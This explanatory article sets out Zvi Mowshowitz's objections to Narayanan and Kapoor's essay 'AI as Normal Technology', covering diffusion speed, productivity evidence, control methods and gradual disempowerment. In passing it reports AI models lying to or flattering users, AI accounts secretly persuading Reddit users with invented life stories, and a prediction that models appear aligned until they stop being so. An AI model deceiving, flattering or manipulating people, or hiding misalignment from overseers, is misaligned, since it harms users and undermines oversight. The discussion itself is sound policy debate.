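# Zvi Mowshowitz's response to "AI as Normal Technology"

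## The essay and Mowshowitz's answer to it

*AI as Normal Technology* is an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published it on 15 April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor compare artificial intelligence (AI) to electricity and the internet. They see it as a general-purpose technology that may transform economies, though slowly, and that people can keep under control without drastic measures. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read weekly newsletter on AI, expects AI to outdo people at most computer work within a few years and thinks people are on course to lose control of it. He disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about how fast AI will spread through work and the economy, and about whether anyone could control machines far more capable than people.

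Narayanan and Kapoor had already criticized exaggerated claims about AI, first in a newsletter called AI Snake Oil and then in a book of the same name. Narayanan also directs Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. On a podcast from EFF, a digital-rights group, he said he is a techno-optimist who wants people to think about what could go wrong. He contrasted his view with that of the investor Marc Andreessen, who he said would let technology companies do as they like and trust that things work out.

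Mowshowitz publishes on a blog called Don't Worry About the Vase. Nathan Labenz, who hosts the AI podcast The Cognitive Revolution, said in the episode *Is o3 AGI?* that Mowshowitz processes "an unbelievable amount of AI information". His weekly posts are numbered, and each has a table of contents and dozens of short sections, many under recurring headings such as "They Took Our Jobs" for employment. Within a section he quotes a passage from a news item, social media post or essay, comments on it and moves on to the next. This format lets him cover a lot, but it also means that he answers arguments one passage at a time, quickly and often sarcastically, and seldom sets out an opponent's whole case before attacking it.

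### The counterpart to *AI 2027*

The essay appeared in the same month as *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In the scenario, AI systems become as good as the best programmers and then take over the research that produces better AI. Each generation speeds up work on the next, and around the end of 2027 the story reaches superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Superintelligence goes beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Definitions of AGI vary, and a good part of this dispute depends on which one is used. A period of rapidly accelerating AI progress is called a takeoff, and a fast takeoff would leave society little time to react.

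In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor reject fast takeoff and decline to offer a long-range scenario. They describe a world with advanced AI but see no need to picture anything later, because they think people will be better able to prepare once that world arrives.

The essay's subtitle, "An alternative to the vision of AI as a potential superintelligence", invited the press's comparison with *AI 2027*. The British magazine Prospect called the essay important, "if much less hyped", and contrasted it with Kokotajlo, who had told the New York Times that current AIs were telling blatant lies nobody had trained or instructed them to tell. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, in *AI Normal Technology* (2025), presented the essay as a challenge to the idea that AI is an existential threat.

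*AI 2027* gives dates, so readers can check its predictions as those dates pass. Narayanan and Kapoor instead make a claim about how technologies come to matter, and in a note to readers they describe their goal as "stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition". They do not try to answer the large literature on superintelligence point by point, which they say would have made the paper several times longer.

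They returned to the comparison later, in a guide to the essay that they published after renaming their newsletter Normal Tech. 4o4 AI's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a summary of that guide, presents the core of the thesis as the causal claim that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when developers build it, so individuals, organisations and policymakers get several chances to intervene. In the guide itself, the authors concede that their worldview can sound almost tautological, and add that contradictory worldviews can each sound that way to the people who hold them.

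They also warned that readers drawn to the essay by disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 may not have understood it. By the same reasoning, a brilliant new model would not refute the thesis either. AI that spreads through the economy in a few years, or that people fail to control, would count against it. The position is consistent, but the decisive evidence would then take longer to arrive than a critic like Mowshowitz is willing to wait.

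### Description, prediction, prescription

Narayanan and Kapoor intend the statement "AI is normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. The description is that today's systems are tools that people use and direct. The prediction is that this will remain true as the systems improve. The prescription, which follows from both, is that society should handle AI with the kinds of policy it already uses for other powerful technologies and should not build its plans around an emergency. They count even technologies as important as electricity as "normal". They use the word to oppose the tendency, which they find in both utopian and dystopian writing, to treat AI as "akin to a separate species".

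A reader can accept some of this and not the rest. Someone might agree that today's AI is a tool but doubt that it will stay one. Someone else might think the prediction is probably right but still want strong precautions in case it is wrong.

The essay has four parts. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the paper, puts each of them as a question:

1. "How soon will AI's transformative effects unfold?" The authors distinguish invention (new methods, such as large language models), innovation (products built on them, such as an AI code editor) and diffusion (the spread of those products through work and institutions), and they expect diffusion to take decades.
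2. "What is the role of labor in a world with advanced AI?" They doubt that superintelligence is a useful concept, and they expect a growing share of human work to consist of directing and supervising AI.
3. "How prepared are we to deal with catastrophic risks?" They go through accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment (an AI pursuing aims that its makers or users did not intend), and they look for much of the protection outside the AI model itself.
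4. "What should policymakers do?" They favour resilience, meaning a society that can absorb shocks it did not foresee, over attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands.

### What Mowshowitz wrote in May 2025

Zvi Mowshowitz discussed this line of thought in two sections of *AI #115* on 8 May 2025, a little over three weeks after the essay came out. Each section includes a few hundred words of his own comment. "A Good Conversation" covers a discussion in Asterisk magazine between Narayanan and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress. "Overcoming Diffusion Arguments Is a Slow Process Without a Clear Threshold Effect" covers an essay on the meaning of AGI, probably a follow-up by Narayanan and Kapoor.

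Neither section is a reply to "AI as Normal Technology". Mowshowitz's comments do not mention the essay or rebut particular passages in it. They are still relevant because Narayanan and Kapoor had promised to elaborate their views in follow-ups, and because the essay also takes the positions he attacks: that AI will spread slowly, and that planning for a world nobody can yet picture can wait. However, people put things more crudely in conversation than in print, so some of his objections may apply to a remark of Narayanan's but not to the argument behind it.

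His overall verdict was harsh. He opened the section on diffusion by wearily asking whether he really had to answer the "AGI won't much matter because diffusion" attack again, then apologised for doing so and told most readers to skip the section. He thought the Asterisk conversation was much better than the usual discussion, and he credited Narayanan with saying what evidence would change his mind about the speed of adoption, but he still found much of the conversation "extremely frustrating".

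Most of that frustration was about control. As Mowshowitz understood him, Narayanan agreed that the world is heading for universal deference to AI models but was not sure that this is a safety risk. Mowshowitz considers it one of the main dangers. Researchers call it gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the future as decisions pass to AI systems, without any sudden takeover.

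Mowshowitz conceded a good deal about the AI of spring 2025, much of it elsewhere in the same issue. He wrote that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, were for now mostly too unreliable to trust outside narrow domains like coding. Narayanan and Kapoor call this the capability-reliability gap, the difference between what an AI can do sometimes and what it does dependably enough for people to trust it. When Micha Kaufman, who runs the freelance marketplace Fiverr, warned that workers without exceptional talent would need a new career within months, Mowshowitz answered that this would not happen in 2025 and was unlikely in 2026. He also denied that o3, which OpenAI had released the day after the essay appeared, was AGI. The economist Tyler Cowen had called it AGI, as The Cognitive Revolution noted. Mowshowitz also wrote that the AI companies were not trying very hard to turn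 their models into good products, a reason for slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor could have used.

Mowshowitz does not fully accept even the essay's description of current AI, though those passages alone might make him seem like an ally. He wrote, half joking, that the models then on sale had "subtly alien and distorted values" and might lie to their users or flatter them. OpenAI had just rolled back an update that made its model GPT-4o absurdly complimentary. Mowshowitz blamed the company for training on customer feedback and overriding its own safety testers. He considers this a small failure of alignment, the task of getting an AI to pursue the aims that its makers or users intend, and he expects such failures to become far more dangerous as AI systems grow more capable.

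The two sides disagree most about what happens after AGI. They may not be far apart on when it will arrive. The estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus for the first general AI system had recently slipped from 2030 to July 2034, which Mowshowitz called an overreaction, though he did not think 2034 was a crazy estimate. By Mowshowitz's account, the essay on AGI accepts that people can build smarter-than-human AI capable of all digital tasks, but claims that this AI would spread over decades, like earlier technologies. He finds such a slow spread hard to take seriously. He defines AGI as roughly AI that "can do all the digital and cognitive things humans can do", and says people chose that threshold because everything changes once AI passes it. Companies could use such systems for AI research, and then to develop the robotics that physical jobs require.

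"AI as Normal Technology" supposes that an AGI might still "fail badly at many real-world tasks". Mowshowitz replies that handling such tasks is the whole point of AGI. Each side's claim depends on how AGI is defined. If an AGI must handle messy real work as well as a person does, Mowshowitz has the better argument, but a company may then announce what it calls AGI well before anyone has built what he means by the term. If AGI means any system that matches people on tests of skill, its arrival could change little for years, but we could learn nothing from that about the more capable system that might come next, which is the one he worries about.

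Mowshowitz agrees with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the group that first warned of human extinction from AI, that AI will kill everyone unless people act to prevent it. He wants a lot of effort to go into creating the ability to pause AI development, which he says is very different from calling for a pause now. According to Mowshowitz, Narayanan would wait for definitive evidence of specific problems before building any such ability. Mowshowitz objects that evidence strong enough to satisfy Narayanan would only prove that people should have acted a year or two earlier.

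## How fast AI spreads through work and the economy

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades even if methods improve arbitrarily fast, because a better model changes nothing at work until someone builds a product on it and people change their habits to suit the product. In an example from a reviewer for the law journal Jotwell, a language model is the invention, a legal research tool built on it is the innovation, and law firms taking up the tool is the diffusion. In his slides, Narayanan divides diffusion into early adoption, such as individuals making simple apps with AI, and later adaptation.

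Narayanan and Kapoor agree that in some fields, general-purpose models that work out of the box are making the middle stage, building applications, unnecessary. Developers can now make a translation app with little effort, and AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself for a few hours. But social media recommender systems also run on general methods, and engineers still write something like a million lines of code around them. Self-driving cars improved through much the same loop as AlphaZero, in which practice produced data that improved the driving. That took over two decades because the practice happened on real roads and developers could not safely scale it up at will.

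Narayanan and Kapoor see the capability-reliability gap in this history and in the trouble companies have had building useful AI agents. The gap can be very wide. In *AI #115*, Mowshowitz noted Toby Ord's analysis of test results from METR, a group that measures what AI agents can do. Ord found that an agent seems to have a roughly fixed chance of failing at any given moment. If an agent completes half of tasks of length h, its chance of completing a task of length t is then 2^(−t/h). An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. It would reach 90% only on tasks of about nine minutes, and 99% only on tasks of less than one minute.

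A company that needs 99% reliability must therefore wait until h is about 69 times as long as the job. That takes roughly six doublings of h from the point where the agent first succeeds at the job half the time. If Ord's pattern holds and agents keep improving steadily, the need for reliability delays adoption by a roughly fixed period. This would explain why impressive agents were of little use in most offices in 2025, and why Mowshowitz did not expect that to last.

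### Hospitals, factories and exams

Narayanan and Kapoor find that in fields where errors do the most harm, such as medicine, criminal justice and child protection, the AI in use is decades behind the research. For an earlier paper, they listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do and make decisions about them. Most used old statistical techniques, usually regression on a few hand-picked variables, and none used transformers, the design behind today's language models.

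Narayanan and Kapoor give safety as a major reason for AI's slow diffusion. Epic, a hospital software company, had a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in internal checks, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it was partly copying the doctor's diagnosis. Errors like this are hard to catch in complicated models, and regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration deliberately slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that diffusion will stay slow wherever the consequences are serious.

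Most office work carries no such risk, and for this work "AI as Normal Technology" draws a comparison with electricity. The paper cites Paul David's finding that electric dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics" for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned the whole building around the production line, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained people. They had to find the right arrangement by experiment. A company that hands out chatbot accounts but keeps all its old meetings and approvals is in a similar position. Much of what its staff know is unwritten, so an AI cannot simply read it, and what one firm learns may not help the next.

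The comparison with electricity is about the delay and doesn't show how large the eventual effect will be. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) contrast the light bulb, which raised productivity growth only until everyone had one, with technologies such as the dynamo, whose effects on growth lasted much longer. They consider how AI will affect innovation a crucial open question. If AI speeds up research, the gains could continue long after every office has adopted it.

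Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust the headline figures on adoption. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it covered only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, or 12 to 84 minutes of a 40-hour week, averaged over all workers. The corresponding estimate of the gain in labour productivity is 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies about a quarter more output per hour of use.

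Generative AI reached 40% of adults within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers had reached only 20% within three. But a chatbot can be free, whereas computers were expensive. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI adoption may well have been slower than PC adoption after accounting for hours of use. They don't say how many hours early owners used their computers, so this remains a possibility.

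The last argument on this topic in "AI as Normal Technology" concerns benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI models. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but this reveals little about whether it can practise law, because the exam rewards memorised knowledge, which language models are good at. Preparing a legal filing takes judgement, and reasonable lawyers disagree about strategy, so nobody can mark it automatically. Forecasts based on such tests have the same problem. A Metaculus question defined "human-machine intelligence parity" by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science, and forecasters gave it a 95% chance by 2040.

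Narayanan and Kapoor prefer studies that give professionals a finished product and measure how much it helps. By 2025, these studies had mostly found modest benefits, with AI assisting people more often than replacing them, though copywriters and translators had already lost a substantial number of jobs.

### Diffusion under pressure

Mowshowitz accepts much of this for the AI of 2025. Ethan Mollick had called o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a "jagged AGI", and in a separate remark that April, Mowshowitz agreed with him that models at this level would change many things but take time to diffuse. In *AI #115*, Mowshowitz granted that generative AI was not yet having massive effects on productivity and blamed diffusion problems, writing that some companies "just push a button marked AI and hope for the best".

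Mowshowitz argues that the speed of diffusion depends on circumstances, above all on how badly people need the new technology, and he objects when people treat slow diffusion as a law of nature. In a section of the same issue separate from his answer on AGI, he points out that the US military takes decades to bring in new weapons in peacetime, but that in past major wars everything changed within a few years. He asks readers to imagine the same for the rest of the economy. If someone built an affordable AGI tomorrow and the US military took 25 years to adopt it, he would not expect the country to survive that long, even leaving aside the danger from the AI itself.

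The war example is good, but it does not apply to every limit that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. An army at war will accept losses from untested equipment that a hospital could never accept from untested software, and a drug trial takes as long as the drug takes to work. However, competition can quickly break habits and office routines, which account for much of the delay outside safety-critical fields.

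Mowshowitz expects competition to make companies hand their decisions to AI, because those that refuse will lose. Narayanan does not seem to find this far-fetched. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses an interview in which he imagines AI taking over most of the big decisions of company heads such as Apple's Tim Cook. The post also discusses whether "normal" is still the right word. When machines took over physical work, people moved to mental work, and it is unclear where they would go when machines take over that as well.

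Narayanan and Kapoor argue that once people automate a task, its cost and value fall, and workers move to tasks that nobody has automated yet, including some that do not exist today. AGI, defined as AI that can do all economically valuable work, would therefore keep getting further away. Mowshowitz replies that if a mind can adapt as he can, only better, it will take his next job as soon as he finds one. If such a mind exists, his argument is stronger, because past workers could move to jobs that the machines replacing them, such as looms, could not learn.

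Much of the dispute over speed is therefore about a kind of AI that did not exist in 2025, one that could write the missing software itself, pick up an office's unwritten rules and propose a better way to organise the work. Mowshowitz expects diffusion to go much faster once people use AI to bring it about. In *AI #115*, he appears to be answering Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AGI is not a milestone*, published a week earlier, on 1 May 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor deny in the subtitle that any "capability threshold" will lead to sudden impacts. Mowshowitz agrees that AGI has no bright line like the one that separates a nuclear bomb from everything else, but he still expects very strong effects once AI is good enough at enough things.

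Narayanan argues on the site of the technology publisher O'Reilly that even recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, would follow the usual patterns. The essay's reason is that AI development already relies heavily on AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the automated share to keep growing gradually.

Electricity is a poor guide to how fast AI will spread, because a sufficiently capable AI could help an office work out how to reorganize its work to use AI, while electricity could not help a factory owner decide where to put the machines. The history of electricity is more useful for judging the steps that depend on people trusting one another, passing laws or running trials.

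### What a small gain is worth

Mowshowitz also reads the small gains reported in 2025 more optimistically. In *AI #115* he cites a study in which workers with licences for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, spent 1.35 fewer hours a week on email. He describes this as an overall productivity gain of 3%. Since 1.35 hours is 3.4% of a 40-hour week, the 3% appears to measure time saved. His account doesn't show that the workers produced 3% more, which would require them to use the saved time productively.

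Only half of them used the tool. If all the savings came from that half, each user saved about 2.7 hours a week, or nearly 7%. Mowshowitz concludes that there is "a ton of room left" for gains. He acknowledges that the users were not a random sample. People who take up a tool unprompted are probably the ones it suits best, so persuading the others might add much less than another 3%.

He then responds to Tyler Cowen's question about whether saving 40 minutes a day matters. That is a little over 8% of an eight-hour day, which he calls a huge deal. If people spend the time on more work, he expects output to rise by far more than 8%, because so much of the day goes to fixed overhead such as compliance, meetings and paperwork. If that overhead takes four of the eight hours, a worker who puts the extra 40 minutes into the other four has 17% more time for productive work.

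Cowen also wondered whether people would just waste the time AI saves them. Mowshowitz says this objection would apply to any productivity gain, and thinks people who waste the time will lose out in the long run. He is probably right about the long run, but his answer again makes the speed of adoption depend on competition.

Another paper Mowshowitz mentions puts AI-assisted work at 1% to 5% of all hours and the time saved at 1.4% of all hours. These figures are consistent only near the top of the range, because at 1% each hour of AI use would have to save 1.4 hours. At 5%, each hour saves about 17 minutes, close to the effect implied by the figures in "AI as Normal Technology". Narayanan and Kapoor took much the same data as evidence that people barely used AI, while Mowshowitz took it as evidence that AI was already useful before anyone had learned to use it properly.

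In *AI #125*, Zvi Mowshowitz quoted a survey by John Hartley and his co-authors that found the use of language models at work rose from 30.1% in December 2024 to 45.6% in June 2025. Hartley thought the growth might be slowing. Mowshowitz answered that it "does not seem slow", and a rise of half in six months is fast. But the survey figure counts people who use AI at work and leaves out their hours of use, the measure Narayanan and Kapoor care about.

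Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in their September 2025 guide on Normal Tech, under the heading "The surreal debate about the speed of diffusion". They again distinguish between access and use. Millions of people can open a new model on the day it comes out, but they need time to work it into what they do. This is a fair answer to anyone who cites ChatGPT's user numbers as proof of rapid change, but it does not address Mowshowitz's point that a more capable AI could do much of the integration itself.

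### Testing the two forecasts

Mowshowitz praised Narayanan for naming evidence that would change his mind about diffusion, but did not repeat what that evidence was. "AI as Normal Technology" contains its own tests: how many hours people use AI, whether it assists workers or replaces them, and whether it has entered work where mistakes are serious. Rapid change on all of these would be hard to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast.

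How fast AI seems to be spreading through programming depends heavily on what one counts. Mowshowitz wrote in May 2025 that AI was writing up to about 25% of the code inside Microsoft, and that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, expected about 50% within a year. Narayanan and Kapoor had just written that AI's impact on real-world software engineering was hard to measure but appeared modest.

Both could be right. AI can write a large share of a company's code without the company producing much more useful software, because engineers still have to decide what to build and check the result. If engineers spend more of their time on these tasks, they are doing the kind of job that Narayanan and Kapoor predict for people in general.

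Kapoor and Narayanan distrust benchmarks, so they have also started to build an alternative. Their new project, CRUX, evaluates AI on "long, messy tasks" (Gwern, 2026, *April 2026 News*). Such tasks are more like the work an office would give an agent than exam questions are, and they test reliability because one bad step can spoil hours of work.

The evidence for the wider economy is mixed. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) find that AI saves many workers a meaningful amount of time. They also find that productivity has grown faster in industries that use more AI, to a similar degree in Europe and the United States. They do not establish that AI caused this, since industries that were already doing well may have adopted it sooner. They find no clear evidence that AI has affected employment at industry level.

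Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted the lack of a clear effect on employment. The link between AI and productivity fits their view less well. If AI caused the productivity gains, they have begun to show in the statistics within a few years, whereas gains from the dynamo took nearly 40 years to appear.

Mowshowitz can accept both findings, because he expects the break to come with more capable systems. But he did make a testable prediction. In May 2025 he wrote that "a few years from now" an AI's answer would, in expectation, always be better than the worker's own in most digital jobs. If AI reaches that level and productivity still rises only slowly for another decade, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been right about diffusion, whereas a jump in productivity within a year or two would vindicate Mowshowitz.

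## Whether superintelligence is possible and people would stay in control

Slow adoption gives people time to react, but that time helps little if AI eventually becomes too capable for anyone to control. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore make a second argument, which does not depend on speed. They doubt that AI will be meaningfully more capable than people assisted by AI, and they expect familiar kinds of oversight to be enough. Mowshowitz rejects both claims. His objections come from his comments on Narayanan's Asterisk interview, other issues of his newsletter and later podcast interviews, so some apply to the essay better than others.

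### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor object to ranking species along a single line of intelligence, as writers on superintelligence often do when they put a future AI far beyond the human end. They argue that nobody has defined intelligence well enough to compare species, let alone measure them all on one scale. They prefer to discuss power, defined as the ability to modify one's environment. Human biology has changed little since prehistory, but people can now alter the planet's climate because they have more knowledge and better tools. In that sense, modern humans are already superintelligent compared with their distant ancestors, and AI is another tool that adds to what people can do.

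Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably increase indefinitely. They divide the feared loss of control into two steps. A more capable AI first gains more power, and people then lose control of it. Those who worry about superintelligence are mostly pessimistic about preventing the first step, so they work on alignment to make the second less dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor want to prevent the first step instead. For example, an AI may know more medicine than any doctor, but it can't prescribe anything until a hospital lets it.

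The distinction is useful, but it leaves open whether people would withhold the power. A system that is good at persuading people or finding flaws in software might get access that nobody meant to give it. Mowshowitz worries mainly that people will hand over the power themselves because the AI makes better decisions. That worry doesn't depend on a single scale of intelligence, so dropping the word "intelligence" doesn't address it.

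Narayanan and Kapoor also see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help. This is nearly true by definition, since a person can always copy the AI's answer, but someone who only copies adds nothing. They concede that chess has reached this point, where the human in a human-AI team can hardly do better than defer to the machine. Much depends on how many other tasks turn out like chess.

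### The claimed ceilings

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to far outperform people at few tasks. They think machines win at chess because people are slow, and that most work doesn't require high-speed calculation. Where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and people run the whole system. In many other fields, chance plays such a large part that even a perfect reasoner would often be wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor call these unavoidable mistakes "irreducible error" and think people already perform close to the limit it sets. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

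The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting skill, shows how such a ceiling could work. If the available evidence gives an event a chance p and a forecaster says q, the expected score is p(1−p) + (q−p)², and lower is better. When p is 70%, a perfect forecaster says 70% and can expect a score of 0.21, while one who says 60% can expect 0.22. If trained forecasters are already that close, a far more capable AI could barely improve on their scores.

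However, the limit depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose people could find, but don't, some obscure facts that would move the chance to 95% half the time and to 45% the other half. An AI that finds them can expect an average score of about 0.15, much better than the supposed limit.

Mowshowitz made a related point in *AI #115*, while discussing o3's skill at working out where a photograph was taken. He wrote that AI can put "an insane amount of effort" into any problem, and he expects it to find whatever a detailed enough analysis could find. This responds to the essay's argument by explaining how AI could pass the human level without a mysterious new kind of intelligence. But a photograph contains the clues to its location, while an election may depend on things that nobody has written down or even decided yet. The essay also compares AI with teams of trained forecasters who have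 simple automated tools, which are harder to beat than one person.

Narayanan and Kapoor complain that persuasion researchers leave out self-interest. In one study they discuss, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, participants in some tests only had to say whether they believed a claim after talking to an AI. Other tests involved a small cost, such as giving a £20 bonus to charity, and people often give to charity anyway.

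The same criticism applies to an experiment that Mowshowitz discussed separately in spring 2025. Researchers from the University of Zurich secretly let AI accounts argue with people on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. The accounts studied users' past posts and sometimes invented life stories for themselves. They succeeded 18% of the time, against a human baseline of 3%. Mowshowitz thought they were at least more persuasive than an average person, and plausibly more persuasive than an expert. He said AI was still a long way from persuading anyone of anything, but he found the arguments that it could never get there entirely unconvincing.

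People lose nothing by conceding a point on an internet forum, so the experiment doesn't test the essay's prediction. But Narayanan and Kapoor give little evidence that human persuaders are near a limit. They also admit that they don't know how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as a persuader's limited patience. Limited patience may not be a minor weakness if an AI can talk to millions of people at once and never tire.

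### Control by ordinary means

If AI stays near the level of well-equipped people, nobody has to build what Narayanan and Kapoor call a "galaxy brain" and then contain it. They see only a limited role for alignment, because it leaves safety decisions to the AI. They are just as doubtful about having a person approve every action, because that removes much of the benefit of automation. Either the person ends up approving actions without checking them, or the company loses to a less careful rival.

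"AI as Normal Technology" favors control methods from ordinary engineering. Auditors test a system before and during use, and monitoring software alerts a person when the system behaves unexpectedly. A circuit breaker stops the system when it crosses a set threshold. The system gets only the access its task requires, a security principle called "least privilege". Designers can make its actions reversible, and simpler, more reliable AI systems can supervise more capable ones. As part of controlling AI, people would also specify exactly what it should do.

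In a separate remark in *AI #115*, Mowshowitz made a prediction about digital jobs that also bears on human control, though he was discussing workers rather than safety. He argued that once an AI's answers are better on average than a person's, a person who thinks the AI is wrong will usually be the one who is wrong, provided the AI has the context it needs. Suppose an AI answers 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly, its overseer answers 80% correctly, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 23 questions in 100. The AI will be right on 19 of those and the overseer on four, so an overseer who always overrules the AI will be wrong in about five of every six disagreements.

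But those four are most of the five questions that the AI gets wrong, so an overseer who treats disagreement as a reason to look again, rather than to overrule, is still very useful. This supports the essay's preference for monitoring, but monitoring gets harder to sustain as AI improves. At 99.9% accuracy, the same overseer would raise about 250 false alarms for every error caught, and few companies would pay for that unless an error could be disastrous. The calculation also assumes that the AI is trying to give the right answer. If it has other aims, its accuracy on past questions is a poor reason to trust it.

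As Mowshowitz read the Asterisk interview, Narayanan doubted that AI could consistently run companies successfully, because rival companies would use similar AIs. Mowshowitz replied that this is exactly the world he fears, since an AI that can't outdo copies of itself may still outdo a human chief executive. His reply answers Narayanan directly and doesn't require AI to be superhuman at everything.

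Narayanan and Kapoor instead expect the market to favour keeping AI under control, because poorly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be good business. Their best example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which reportedly has a strong safety culture, leads the field in safety. Cruise deployed its cars more aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notorious for its lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped cause these results. They acknowledge that companies in many industries have cut corners on safety when others suffered the harm, and they want regulators to make companies bear the consequences. They exclude military AI from the analysis, which is a large omission in an argument about arms races.

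Mowshowitz doubts that the market punishes misaligned AI. In August 2026, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, he pointed out that people grew attached to the flattering GPT-4o and that some still demanded its return. He described o3 as a liar that everyone used anyway because it was the best reasoning model available. He thinks customers want reliability but want capability more. His examples are compatible with the essay's, because everyone can see a car crash and a regulator can take away a licence, whereas a user may enjoy flattery or never notice a lie. He opposes laws about how companies train AI and would make developers strictly liable when an AI does something that would be a crime for a person. Narayanan and Kapoor could also accept this remedy.

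Audits could also be most reassuring shortly before they fail, if a prediction that Mowshowitz attributes to safety researchers is right. In *AI #165*, from spring 2026, he objected to the claim that alignment was proving easier than these researchers had predicted. He said they had predicted that models would look more aligned until they weren't. The prediction is hard to test because good behaviour counts as evidence both for and against it.

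### Who should have powerful AI

For catastrophic risks, Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience and decentralization over keeping AI in a few hands. They imagine an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device, then malfunctions and destroys data on a huge scale. They see concentrated power as the larger problem in this case, because a mistake by one of many smaller agents would do less damage. They also argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

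Mowshowitz thinks decentralization leads to a different disaster. In a separate remark from April 2025, he argued that calling for everyone to have the most capable superhuman AI amounts to calling for gradual disempowerment. No one would choose to put AI in charge of society, but because everyone would be trying to keep up with everyone else, no one could take the decisions back. He expected this to happen fairly fast and probably to end in human extinction.

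Mowshowitz rejects the essay's premise on this point. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that superintelligent AI is not coming, and that the risks of giving up too much control will act as a natural check. That check works when a company suffers from its own recklessness. It is weaker against gradual disempowerment, because the harm would fall on people who took no part in any one company's decision, and each step might be profitable for everyone who took it.

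In the 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Mowshowitz said that if a small group controls the most powerful AI, it can slow down and reserve some areas of life for human decisions, but everyone else depends on that group. If nobody has such control, the outcome depends on competition. He called all the options terrifying and accused people of choosing the danger they happen to understand less badly. He also argued that even if alignment were solved, AIs that faithfully serve competing owners could leave humans unable to compete. A 95% chance of solving alignment would therefore leave at least a 5% chance of doom, and possibly much more.

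Mowshowitz's strongest objection to resilience is that some shocks give people little chance to learn from smaller ones first. Cyberattackers tend to hit soft targets before harder ones, which gives defenders warning and a chance to learn. He thinks an engineered disease is closer to all or nothing, because it either can sustain a pandemic or can't. A society may handle a hundred small attacks well and learn little that helps with the first serious pandemic. Resilience could still include vaccines and disease monitoring, but people would have to build them before the shock.

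Mowshowitz wants to slow the most advanced AI work by limiting training runs and the computing power available to unreleased models. He would start supporting a global pause if AI took over AI research on a large scale, or if attackers with AI gained a lead that defenders could not close by releasing a better model first. *AI as Normal Technology* puts off considering such later stages. It argues that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about an industrial world, but not about electricity or computers.

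In *AI #115*, Mowshowitz answered the same argument from Narayanan by pointing to the US Constitution, whose framers planned for changes they could not foresee. It's an odd example, because a constitution that people can amend is a good case of resilience. But people can amend it only while they have the power to do so, and he expects them to lose that power before the danger is obvious. He also argued that even if AI improves continuously, its use could advance in jumps, because companies can suddenly get much more out of existing models.

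The case for spreading AI widely does not depend on AI being a normal technology. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, says that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about policy for the wrong reason. It argues that because AI is abnormal, slowing defensive uses while adversaries speed up their attacks would be especially dangerous. However, this argument supports keeping a Western lead and fits poorly with decentralization.

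### Two worldviews

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor answered critics of the essay in Normal Tech's guide, describing the dispute as a clash of worldviews. They said they had stated their own worldview because the superintelligence worldview contradicts it. They used "normal technology" to mean that people should treat AI as they treat other powerful general-purpose technologies, which is why the title has no "a" before the phrase. They denied that they had sorted technologies into normal and abnormal ones and put AI in the first group. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had made the opposing case in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which rejects the comparison with earlier technologies and so challenges the premise behind the essay's policies.

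The philosopher Seth Lazar distinguished two ways AI could be normal, and Mowshowitz adopted the distinction in *AI #165*. AI could be "intrinsically normal", with properties like those of electricity or plumbing, or "extrinsically normal", constrained by society as other technologies are. Lazar thought that Narayanan and Kapoor mostly meant the second. Mowshowitz called the first a "zombie claim" and said events had already disproved it. He believes the second is false too, but he accepts that the question is open and says he would be very happy to be wrong.

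Mowshowitz's confidence about the first claim therefore counts against calling AI a mere tool, but not against the prediction that institutions can constrain it. The difference in worldviews fairly explains why the two sides talk past each other, but it doesn't excuse either side from making predictions. "AI as Normal Technology" does make some that could be tested, since it predicts limits to how good AI can get at forecasting and persuasion.

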